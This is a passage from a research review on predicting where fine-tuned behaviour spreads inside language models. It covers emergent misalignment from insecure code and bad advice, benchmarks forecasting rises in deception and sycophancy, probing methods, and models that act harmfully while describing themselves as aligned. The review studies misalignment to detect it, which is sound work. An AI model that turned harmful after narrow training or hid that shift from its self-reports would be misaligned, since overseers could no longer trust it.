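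Nadaf trained copies of the model on insecure code, presented either as ordinary help or as material for a security course, and measured $M_i$ at six points up to step 375. Across groups of questions, the forecast had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change. It is better than the lasso in that it needed no results from a fine-tuned model.

Most of its success again came from target effects. The forecasts for the two framings had a correlation of 0.99 across the question groups, so they predicted nearly the same pattern whether or not the code was educational. The first step on ordinary harmless chat aligned even more closely with the change towards harmful answers than the first step on insecure code did.

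The measured change was also in probabilities rather than in the model's answers. A judge rated 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of freely written answers as misaligned for the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational controls. A forecast of which probabilities will change can therefore be accurate without showing which dataset will produce more harmful answers.

### How much a trait changes and where it appears

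*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. Each vector is the difference in average activation between responses that show a trait and responses that don't. Developers need only a description of the trait in words to compute its vector, which they can use to monitor or change the trait.

Such a vector is suited to forecasting how much a trait will change. For example, a developer could project the answers in a training set onto the vector for flattery and expect a larger increase in flattery from data with larger projections. But this gives only one number for each trait and dataset, so it does not show whether the model will flatter users about medicine, finance or both. To forecast that, the developer would also need to measure how the vector relates to each category.

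Training loss also predicts the amount of change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared fine-tunes on risky financial advice that used different learning-rate schedules, and found that runs with lower training loss were generally more misaligned elsewhere. The correlation between loss and harmlessness was 0.75 on the 320 benchmark questions and 0.51 on 200 everyday ones. All these runs used the same data, so the loss indicates how thoroughly a model learned the behaviour. Developers know the loss only once training has begun.

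### How stable is emergent misalignment?

A forecast is useful only if the behaviour appears reliably. Rao and colleagues tested whether it does by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Nadaf used, alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back.

The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues had matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again after realigning it. The apparently lasting recovery had depended on answer length, which was unrelated to whether the advice was good. Length could mislead a test of category maps in the same way if it differs between categories and also affects how well the model learns a behaviour.

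Earlier work had reported that the LoRA weights abruptly changed direction as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn around step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later training phases, the weights changed direction many times, whether or not the model was becoming misaligned.

The study shows that a visible internal change during fine-tuning does not reliably indicate a change in behaviour. This is a warning about measurement more than evidence against emergent misalignment, which also appeared in its experiments. The study used one model and eight test questions, and its weight measurements do not test forecasts based on the original model's activations.

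### Forecasting from the text of the training data

Forecasting is also possible without activations. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The task in each case is to predict whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will cause a real increase in one kind of misbehaviour. The categories are types of behaviour rather than topics.

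For each type, the model answers 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times, and each question has one misaligned option. An increase counts as real only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. A paired statistical test across the 200 questions finds a significant increase ($p < 0.05$).
2. The average increase exceeds the model's normal drift, $\hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after six harmless fine-tunes. The researchers chose the multiplier $K$ for each model to keep false positives at or below 5 per cent.

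Suppose harmless training raises the rate of deceptive choices by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $K$ is 2. A rise must then exceed 0.8 points to count. Among datasets other than the harmless controls, about 15 per cent of the increases that counted under this rule were below one percentage point.

The forecaster combines four inputs in a logistic regression:

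- how often this type of misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tunes
- a language model's rating of how coherently the dataset encourages this type
- the dataset's highest such rating for any type, as a measure of how broadly it may corrupt a model
- how often the target model already chose the misaligned options

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the five most capable models and on held-out datasets. Its AUROC was 0.801, and its accuracy was 69.7 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of real increases and other cases. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.65. However, the 426 test cases came from just 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across random splits of the benchmark.

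Refitting the regression without some of its inputs shows what it relies on:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.797 |
| Without the rating for the specific type | 0.802 |
| Without either rating of the dataset | 0.736 |
| Without the past frequency of the type | 0.655 |

The full model scores slightly lower here than in the main test because the researchers fitted it on less data. The past frequency of a misbehaviour is a target effect, and the broad rating of a dataset is a source effect. The rating for the specific type was meant to capture the relation between source and target, but leaving it out did not make the predictions worse. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the broad rating, so it added almost no separate information. As in Askin and colleagues' small matrix, most of the predictive power came from general tendencies of the source and the target.

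Multiple-choice answers may also differ from ordinary behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove training examples, the filtering usually reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations.

### Do activations add anything to text similarity?

These experiments do not show whether activations predict where a behaviour will spread better than similarity of meaning does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared activations with random directions and shuffled scores, but not with a measure of how similar the texts are. A text-embedding model might have identified many of the same risky questions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* ruled out shared words as the whole explanation, but did not compare activations with similarity of meaning.

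Chen and colleagues mention two approaches that use internal representations to forecast the effects of training, but they did not run either on their benchmark, partly because many of their test models are proprietary and their activations are not available. They cite the target model's own rate of misaligned choices as the nearest substitute, which had an AUROC of 0.410 by itself. That rate measures behaviour, so its poor result is not evidence against activations. Their AUROC of 0.801 also cannot be compared with the lasso's $R^2$, because the AUROC is for predicting whether a type of misbehaviour increases, while the $R^2$ is for predicting scores on individual questions.

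In the task-preference experiment with Gemma-3-27B, activations predicted the model's preferences on new topics far better than text embeddings did. Activations can therefore contain information about a model's behaviour that is hard to recover from the text. But these were the original model's preferences, and predicting how fine-tuning will change a model may be harder.

Researchers could make the same comparison for behaviour transfer by adding text-embedding distance to the regression with source and target effects, then adding activation distance. They could then check whether activation distance improves predictions for a category left out of the fitting. The most informative pairs would be close on one measure and far apart on the other, such as prompts that are similar in meaning but far apart in the model's activations.

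## Why do probe results and behaviour come apart?

A probe's score can be a poor guide to behaviour for several reasons, and each needs a different check.

### Information the model does not use

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) trained small transformers (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) on an invented language in which every noun had its own shape. In the sentence "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", *mundi* names the shape that all blickets share, while the words for colour and texture vary from one blicket to the next. Children who learn nouns like these come to expect that shape will define the next noun too. Cacioli tested whether next-word prediction is enough for a transformer to learn the same expectation.

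In the largest models, a linear probe at layer 6 identified the shapes of trained nouns with 99.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 11.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The models also always preferred a trained noun's shape to a wrong one. For new nouns, they chose correctly only 51 to 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

The test with new nouns could not have shown that the models failed to apply knowledge they had, although the result looks that way. The models had never seen a new noun paired with its shape, so even a learner who knew that shape defines categories would have had to guess the noun's shape. The models could also barely tell the new nouns apart. Training had never adjusted the initial vectors for these words, and their activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.999.

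In a more informative follow-up test, Cacioli put one example in the prompt, such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about zulls. A learner who had grasped the rule would expect the next zull to be *sallo* too. The example improved the average rank of the right shape from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had apparently become more likely to repeat a recent word, whatever the noun. In another version of the language, texture defined some of the nouns. The models chose the right texture for these nouns 98 to 100 per cent of the time when the usual sentence template was present, but 14 to 24 per cent of the time when the noun appeared alone. They seem to have relied mainly on the template.

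Shuffling the labels, as Cacioli did, can show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a stricter version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no grammatical content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

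A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have memorised nearly all the answers. When the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, the network scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

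Selectivity still does not show whether the model uses the information. To test that, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations and measured what happened to the output:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations so as to remove the directions that the probe used.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
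4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original output.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, to measure the damage that any such change would cause.

They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. When the word to be predicted was left visible, the intact model predicted it correctly about 94 per cent of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

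| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction without random directions | Word prediction without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
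| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could detect from BERT's activations where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction at all. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech almost destroyed word prediction, although probe accuracy was only a few points higher than for phrase boundaries. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The result for grammatical dependencies is also hard to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage.

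Whether a property counts as unused also depends on whether the word being predicted is hidden, as it is in BERT's training. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 0.5 points. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which an intervention on the last layer would miss. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

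Researchers can apply the same check to a category map by removing the directions that separate medical from financial questions and seeing whether the model still answers the two kinds differently. If it does, those directions did not cause the difference.

### Scores near the maximum

Harmfulness probes on Olmo 3 7B had high early scores. Most of these scores fell when the researchers reworded the test prompts, but the scores for violence and privacy violations stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network. An untrained network can't have learned what violence is, so the prompts must have contained some other cue.

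The researchers then used test sets in which the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones and kept their structure. The untrained network scored near chance on these sets, and the AUROC rose fairly steadily during training, as it should for a concept that the model is learning. Some harmless prompts also had a version with different phrasing and sentence structure, and scores on these versions were again high early in training. Sentence structure, like word choice, can therefore make two categories separable.

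Harmfulness directions that all had a high AUROC on the ordinary test set also differed greatly in their effect on behaviour. The researchers took these directions from six stages of training and added each one to the finished chat model, which normally refused about 31 per cent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made the model's output incoherent, and after rescaling they still didn't control refusals reliably. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had modest but predictable effects, and those from after chat training had much stronger ones. Part of the difference may be because activations were organised differently early in training, so an early direction may not correspond to anything in the finished model.

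AUROC becomes insensitive once two categories are well separated. If a probe's scores for the two categories follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling $d$ from 1 to 2 raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.92. Doubling it again to 4 gives 0.998, and after that there is almost no room for improvement, however far apart the categories move. A predictor that has nearly the same value everywhere cannot explain why outcomes differ, which is why the probe's score failed to predict the order of transfer in the earlier two-category example.

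Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a score comes from the dataset. If the untrained copy scores almost as well, the categories in the test set need to be matched more closely. If the trained model's score is high and the untrained copy's is not, researchers should check how much the trained model's score varies between pairs of categories before predicting anything from it, and switch to a measure without a ceiling, such as $d$.

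### Similarity and task difficulty

Similar activations can appear to predict transfer, or to prevent it, only because some tasks are easier than others. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) examined this with *function vectors*, directions that can make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To make one for antonyms, Nadaf averaged the last-token activations of 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for 15 prompts without them. Adding this vector to the activation of a new prompt should make the model answer with an antonym.

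The experiment covered 12 tasks, such as forming past tenses and naming capital cities, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task had eight prompt templates. For example, the antonym templates included "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, giving 4,032 ordered pairs across the six models.

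The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors added little to predictions of how well vectors transferred between those templates. Task identity alone explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

An earlier study of only three tasks found a correlation of −0.57 between similarity and transfer, but the vectors for two of those tasks hardly worked even on their own templates. With 12 tasks, the correlation was between −0.20 and 0.13. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the average correlation within tasks was slightly positive, but combining easy and hard tasks made the overall correlation negative.

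Nadaf also counted *dissociations*, in which two vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but the accuracy after transfer was below 0.40. The rate ranged from 34.9 per cent in the instruction-tuned Gemma to 77.6 per cent in the base Mistral. These figures exaggerate how often transfer failed, because the accuracy threshold is the same for easy and hard tasks. Average accuracies in the base Llama model show the problem:

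| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| Colours of objects | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

The vectors for object colours worked as well on other templates as on their own, yet a typical pair would count as a dissociation if its cosine was high enough. Translation into Spanish lost more accuracy than any other task in this model, but a typical pair would not count, because its accuracy of 0.656 is above the threshold. Measuring accuracy relative to the original template, as a transfer ratio does, would avoid both problems.

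The experiment also tested steering vectors across different wordings of the same task, in models without further training, so it did not compare categories or measure how a trained behaviour spreads. It used plain cosine similarity, which predicted probe transfer much less well than the covariance-weighted version. The result is good evidence that difficulty can distort a correlation, but it does not show that similarity between categories is useless for predicting where a trained behaviour will spread.

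Researchers can detect this kind of distortion by looking for the correlation within each task, or by including source and target effects before adding similarity. Source effects were large here. How well a vector worked on its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with how well it worked on the others.

### When a probe finds nothing

The same study also found the opposite case, in which a direction changed behaviour although the answer could not be read from the activations. Nadaf looked for the answer with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final read-out to the activations at earlier layers. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, function vectors worked but the right answer was rarely among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer. For capital cities in the base Llama model, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88, but the right answer was in the lens's top ten for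 only 5.6 per cent of prompts.

Nadaf then trained a small neural network to find the answer, with a control task adapted from Hewitt and Liang. The network succeeded in five of the ten cases, so in those five the information had been present in a form that the lens could not detect. The control also prevented a false positive for colour. The network's ten best guesses included an object's correct colour 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but networks trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them.

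The gap between steering and reading is probably smaller than it looks, because the two were scored differently. A steered answer counted as correct if the right string appeared anywhere in the first few tokens of the output, so repeating a whole word could count as naming its first letter. The lens had to identify the answer's first token. Scoring both methods on the same token would show how much of the gap is real. Until then, the cases that the neural network resolved are the best evidence that information can be present even when a probe fails to find it.

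### Knowing and acting

A probe sometimes detects something that ought to change the model's behaviour but hardly does. One exploratory experiment, published as a forum post, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declines to answer questions that have no answer. It used 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as questions about the future or with contradictory premises. At layer 15, a linear probe distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4 per cent, but the model abstained on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones. A probe trained to predict whether the model would correctly abstain reached at most 74.1 per cent.

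On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered had activations slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the probe's direction than the questions on which it abstained, so they were not borderline cases. The post suggests that the most clearly unanswerable questions may also be the silliest, which could lead the model to play along.

The model also abstained on 27 per cent of the *answerable* questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Its abstentions therefore had almost nothing to do with answerability, unless the labels are wrong. They may be, because a language model with 3 billion parameters judged the answers and a person checked only 15 of them. The probe may also have separated the questions by source rather than by answerability, since the answerable ones came from existing quiz datasets and the unanswerable ones did not. And some of the unanswerable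 questions are matters of opinion, so giving a thoughtful answer to them is not a mistake.

The experiment did not measure the angle between the directions for answerability and abstaining, or steer the model along either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) compared what models do with how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions ten times and counted a question as harmful if any of its ten answers was harmful. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

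| Fine-tuned on | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were as harmful as any of the others, but always identified with the aligned system. The pattern also appeared when the models were tested on recognising their own answers. The model trained on financial advice recognised 99 per cent of its very harmful answers as its own, while the one trained on insecure code recognised 14 per cent. In Llama 3.1 70B, models trained on the same three datasets again chose the aligned description, in 86 to 99 per cent of trials. The contrast is less sharp on other measures. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the Qwen models that chose the aligned description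 rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04.

In each fine-tuned Qwen model, Weckauff and colleagues computed one direction from harmful and harmless answers and another from the model's descriptions of itself as misaligned or aligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Probes detected harmful answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.95 and misaligned self-descriptions with an AUROC above 0.9, but neither kind of probe worked reliably on the other's data. This fits the idea that a model can change its behaviour without changing how it describes itself.

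The fact that the directions were close to perpendicular does not explain why some models changed both their behaviour and their self-descriptions, because the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the three models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour. The model trained on medical advice had a harmfulness direction similar to those of the legal and security models (cosines of 0.70 to 0.72), although its self-description was the opposite of theirs. The self-assessment probe's task was also easy, because its input was activations averaged over the words in which the model stated its assessment. Weckauff and colleagues call the analysis of activations preliminary.

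Researchers could run a stronger check by training one probe on the fact the model should respond to and another on its actual response, then testing each probe on the other's labels. Steering the model along the first probe's direction would show whether changing the represented fact changes the response. If it does not, a probe for that fact is a poor predictor of the model's behaviour.

### Traces of the fine-tuning itself

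Comparing two fine-tuned models raises a further problem, because any fine-tuning changes the activations. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One version was trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other on plausible but wrong answers. A linear probe distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of 1.000 in four models and 0.9997 in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B.

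Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random samples of data that had nothing to do with honesty. A probe could tell those copies apart almost perfectly too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. We should therefore expect near-perfect separation between any two fine-tunes, whether or not they behave differently, so the earlier result doesn't show that the models had formed a clear internal representation of dishonesty.

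Zolfaghari found that the average cosine between this trace of fine-tuning and the honesty direction was below 0.05 in every model, and argues that the two are therefore mostly distinct. But a low cosine cannot show that the supposed honesty direction is more than a trace of the training runs that produced it. Each pair of fine-tuned copies may differ along a different direction, so the direction that separates the two control copies need not resemble the trace left in the other pair.

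In other tests, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU exam questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the training questions, but it is then unclear why the probe worked on MMLU, where the wording is entirely different. The steering experiments did not settle whether the direction affects behaviour. With only 60 questions per setting, the rate of wrong answers mostly changed little and did not vary consistently with steering strength. Stronger steering also often made the model produce repetitive nonsense.

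To separate the two explanations, researchers can train several copies of the model on correct answers and several on wrong ones, varying the random seed and the sample of questions. A probe fitted to some of the copies should work on the others. If it fails, it was detecting individual training runs. A category map made from the original model avoids this problem because all its activations come from the same network, but studies that measure how fine-tuning moves those categories need the extra copies.

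## Does changing the representation change how behaviour transfers?

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. If a behaviour spreads between two categories with similar activations, the similar activations may cause the spread, or similar wording may cause both. To find out which, experimenters can change the activations directly, keep the training data and the test the same, and measure transfer again.

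The meaning of the result depends on what the intervention changes. In the two-category example, moving the centres apart increased separability, while raising $s$ strengthened the shared component and left separability unchanged. Interventions on real networks rarely isolate one of these changes.

### An artificial world with two groups of cities

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small transformers on an artificial world with exactly known geometry, a flat map of 5,175 cities. Each city appeared only as an arbitrary identifier, in statements such as `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728`, which gives the distance between two cities. There were seven such geometric tasks, and a model could do them well only by inferring the cities' positions. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, but the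 pretraining statements mixed the two groups freely.

Fine-tuning then introduced the new task of giving the signed angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. Each training example used four cities from the same group. The test examples combined cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. Because the training data covered both groups, the test measures whether a model that has learned the task separately in each group can apply it across the two, rather than whether a behaviour learned on one category appears in another.

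Guessing at random gives an accuracy of 0.06, and always giving the most common angle gives 0.10. Yang and Park counted a score as transfer only if it exceeded 0.205, just above the best result from models that had never learned how the groups relate.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5 per cent band, but transfer ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 62 models exceeded the threshold. Most of the others had still learned the task within each group, where the median accuracy was 0.89. The seed used for fine-tuning mattered much less. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in transfer.

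### Supplying the true map

To test whether the models' internal maps caused these differences, Yang and Park gave some models the cities' correct coordinates. A learned linear function turned each city's two coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of the city's identifier, at every layer after the first, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so each city still had its own consistent vector, but it encoded the wrong location.

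| Coordinates added | Accuracy within groups | Accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True | 0.97 | 0.90 |

This experiment used a separate version of the setup, so its figures can be compared only with each other. The shuffled control shows that the gain came from the correct geometry rather than from simply having a fixed label for each city.

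Yang and Park did not measure how separable the two groups were in these models, but the true coordinates separate the groups better than the shuffled ones do. Cities in the Americas lie west of nearly all the others, so the true coordinates put the two groups in different regions, while the shuffled coordinates mix them. Transfer was high with the true coordinates and low with the shuffled ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if separation confined a behaviour to its category. The true coordinates also gave both groups the same axes, so a step east or north meant the same thing in each.

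The models also received the coordinates during the test, and when Yang and Park removed them, accuracy fell to chance or below. The 0.90 is therefore an upper limit for a model given a perfect map, and a model that has to build its own may never get close to it.

### Copying activations and copying outputs

A second intervention used maps that models had learned for themselves. Yang and Park took a model with high transfer as the teacher and a model with low transfer as the recipient, and proceeded in two stages:

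1. Continue the recipient's pretraining on ordinary pretraining text, with an added penalty that pulls its activations towards the teacher's.
2. Fine-tune the recipient on the angle task within groups, and keep the penalty on.

For an input $x$, the penalty is

$$\lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2$$

where $h_5$ is the activation after the fifth of the six layers. In the comparison condition, the recipient learned to match the teacher's predicted probabilities for the next token instead. The table shows accuracy across groups. The last column is for a model whose pretraining data never related the two groups.

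| Intervention | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 | Groups never related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Copying outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying outputs, five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 | – |
| Copying activations | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Copying the outputs did bring the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's, with the divergence between their probabilities falling from 0.060 to 0.026 in one poor model and from 0.095 to 0.021 in the other. But even before copying, the teacher and recipients agreed on the most likely next token 81 per cent of the time. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers on what they have learned and still differ greatly in how they generalise a new task. Pulling a recipient's activations towards its own earlier state did not help either, so the improvement from pulling them towards the teacher's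 did not come from the penalty limiting how much the model changed.

The result holds for more than these two recipients. When Yang and Park copied one good model's activations into eight other models, seven of their scores rose from 0.07–0.15 to 0.27–0.35.

Both stages were necessary. When the penalty stopped before fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Fine-tuning can evidently undo a good map as well as use it, which is a problem for any forecast based on activations measured beforehand.

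Copying replaces the whole pattern of layer-5 activations, so it changes both separability and whatever the groups share. The models in the last column are better evidence of which matters. No statement in their pretraining data involved cities from both groups, so each model learned two separate maps, with little to determine how the two should line up. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models exceeded the transfer threshold.

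Yang and Park then supplied the missing statements after pretraining, by training these models further on all seven original tasks with cities from both groups. The two maps became less distinct but did not merge, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold. Fine-tuning the models to copy activations from a teacher that had learned a single map did work, even though the fine-tuning data contained only within-group examples. The relation between the groups must therefore have come from the teacher, which is good evidence that the models had lacked a shared component, here a common coordinate system.

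### Why the pretrained maps predicted so little

Yang and Park also tried to predict transfer across the 278 models from measurements of the pretrained activations. They measured separability as the distance between the centres of the two groups, and probe transfer using a probe for the cities' coordinates. Neither these measurements nor the other geometric summaries, such as the effective number of dimensions, had a correlation with behaviour transfer stronger than 0.16, whether positive or negative.

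This is one of the most direct tests of whether separability predicts generalisation, but it compares the same two groups across many models, whereas a category map compares many categories within one model. Also, 216 of the models scored below the transfer threshold, where much of the variation may be noise, so even a useful measure could have had a low correlation.

The best predictor was the accuracy of a linear probe trained to read the answer to the new task from the pretrained model, at the position where the model would have to give it. The probe used only within-group examples, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.32 with transfer. Keeping only the tenth of models with the highest probe accuracy would have retained seven of the 15 best models, those that scored 0.30 or more. Keeping the tenth with the lowest pretraining loss would have retained two. The 95 per cent interval for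 this difference includes zero, so the difference is uncertain.

The same probe's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the layer-5 activations away from a recent snapshot. Without the penalty, models with poor maps had fitted the training data by changing those maps. With it, they could no longer learn the task well even within groups, where accuracy now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. This is consistent with the kernel argument, in which initial similarities predict the result only if they stay roughly constant during training.

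Yang and Park acknowledge that they showed the representation determines transfer but did not find which of its properties is responsible. Their strongest practical method, copying activations, raised poor models to only about 0.28, while the true coordinates gave 0.90.

### A partial replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of open language models. The 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models each come in ten versions pretrained with different seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned these versions on which city each of 400 invented people lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training data also included the question of which country they live in. They tested the models on that question for the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts learned separately.

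In the worst copy of the 160M model, ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 0.222 on this test. Copying activations from a strong copy at layer 10 of 12 raised accuracy to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control that used the model's own original activations. At layer 2, using the strong copy's activations did no better than the control.

The 410M test used two teachers, two recipients, three layers and three penalty weights. Copying activations at layer 20 or 22 of 24 raised one recipient's accuracy from 0.278 to 0.47–0.56 and the other's from 0.370 to 0.48–0.55. In 22 of the 24 combinations at those two layers, every run with copied activations beat every control run. Copying outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

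An earlier attempt with the 410M model, at layers 8 and 12 and with heavier penalties, did not beat the control in any setting. Yang and Park chose deeper layers and lighter penalties after seeing this, so the success rate in the later test overstates how easily the method works. The later test also replicates only one part of the argument. It supports the claim that internal representations affect generalisation in language models, but it provides little evidence about separability, because the 160 people in the test were the same kind of people as those in training and there was no second category to separate them from.

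### New cities and old tasks

The artificial world comes from an earlier paper, which examines how behaviour spreads between tasks. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, first trained separate models on each of the seven tasks and compared their maps with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For the same set of cities in two models,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

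where $K$ and $L$ are tables of the inner products between the cities' centred activations in each model. The value is 1 if both models arrange the cities in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Models trained on different single tasks produced quite different maps, and the map from the distance task resembled the others least. Training on two tasks at once made the maps much more alike, even between models with no task in common, whose average CKA was about 0.85 in the later layers. A model trained on all seven tasks had a recognisable world map along its main directions of variation.

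Park then fine-tuned copies of this seven-task model on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Each copy learned about Atlantis mainly through one task, and Park tested it on Atlantis questions from all seven. The results form a transfer matrix with tasks as the categories. Learning about the cities through angles helped with every other task, but learning about them through distances helped with none, even though the original model seemed to use a single map for everything.

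The similarity between the maps of two single-task models partly predicted transfer between those tasks in the seven-task model, but the relation is weak. The similarity measure, CKA, is symmetric, so it cannot explain why the angle task transfers to the distance task but not the reverse. The distance task was also dissimilar to every other task and transferred to none of them, so it alone may account for much of the correlation.

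Distance did more harm when Park combined it with a second task. These combinations worked less well than training on the better of the two tasks alone. A coordinate probe trained on ordinary cities also made errors nearly ten times as large on Atlantis after these combinations as after combinations without distance. A model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location of Atlantis did not cause the larger errors.

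Atlantis has its own region of the map even when the model places it correctly, so a probe could probably distinguish it from the other cities whether or not the model places it correctly. The cases differed in whether the model represented the new cities in the shared coordinates. Park calls the findings correlational because the experiments varied the training task and did not directly set how similar the maps were. The findings do show that a network can use a common map to answer questions while fine-tuning stores new information elsewhere.

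### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Nobody knows the true map for a property such as harmfulness, so experiments on larger language models usually remove or add a component and observe the effect. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removed directions while a model was learning to write insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. The method, known as CAFT, has three steps:

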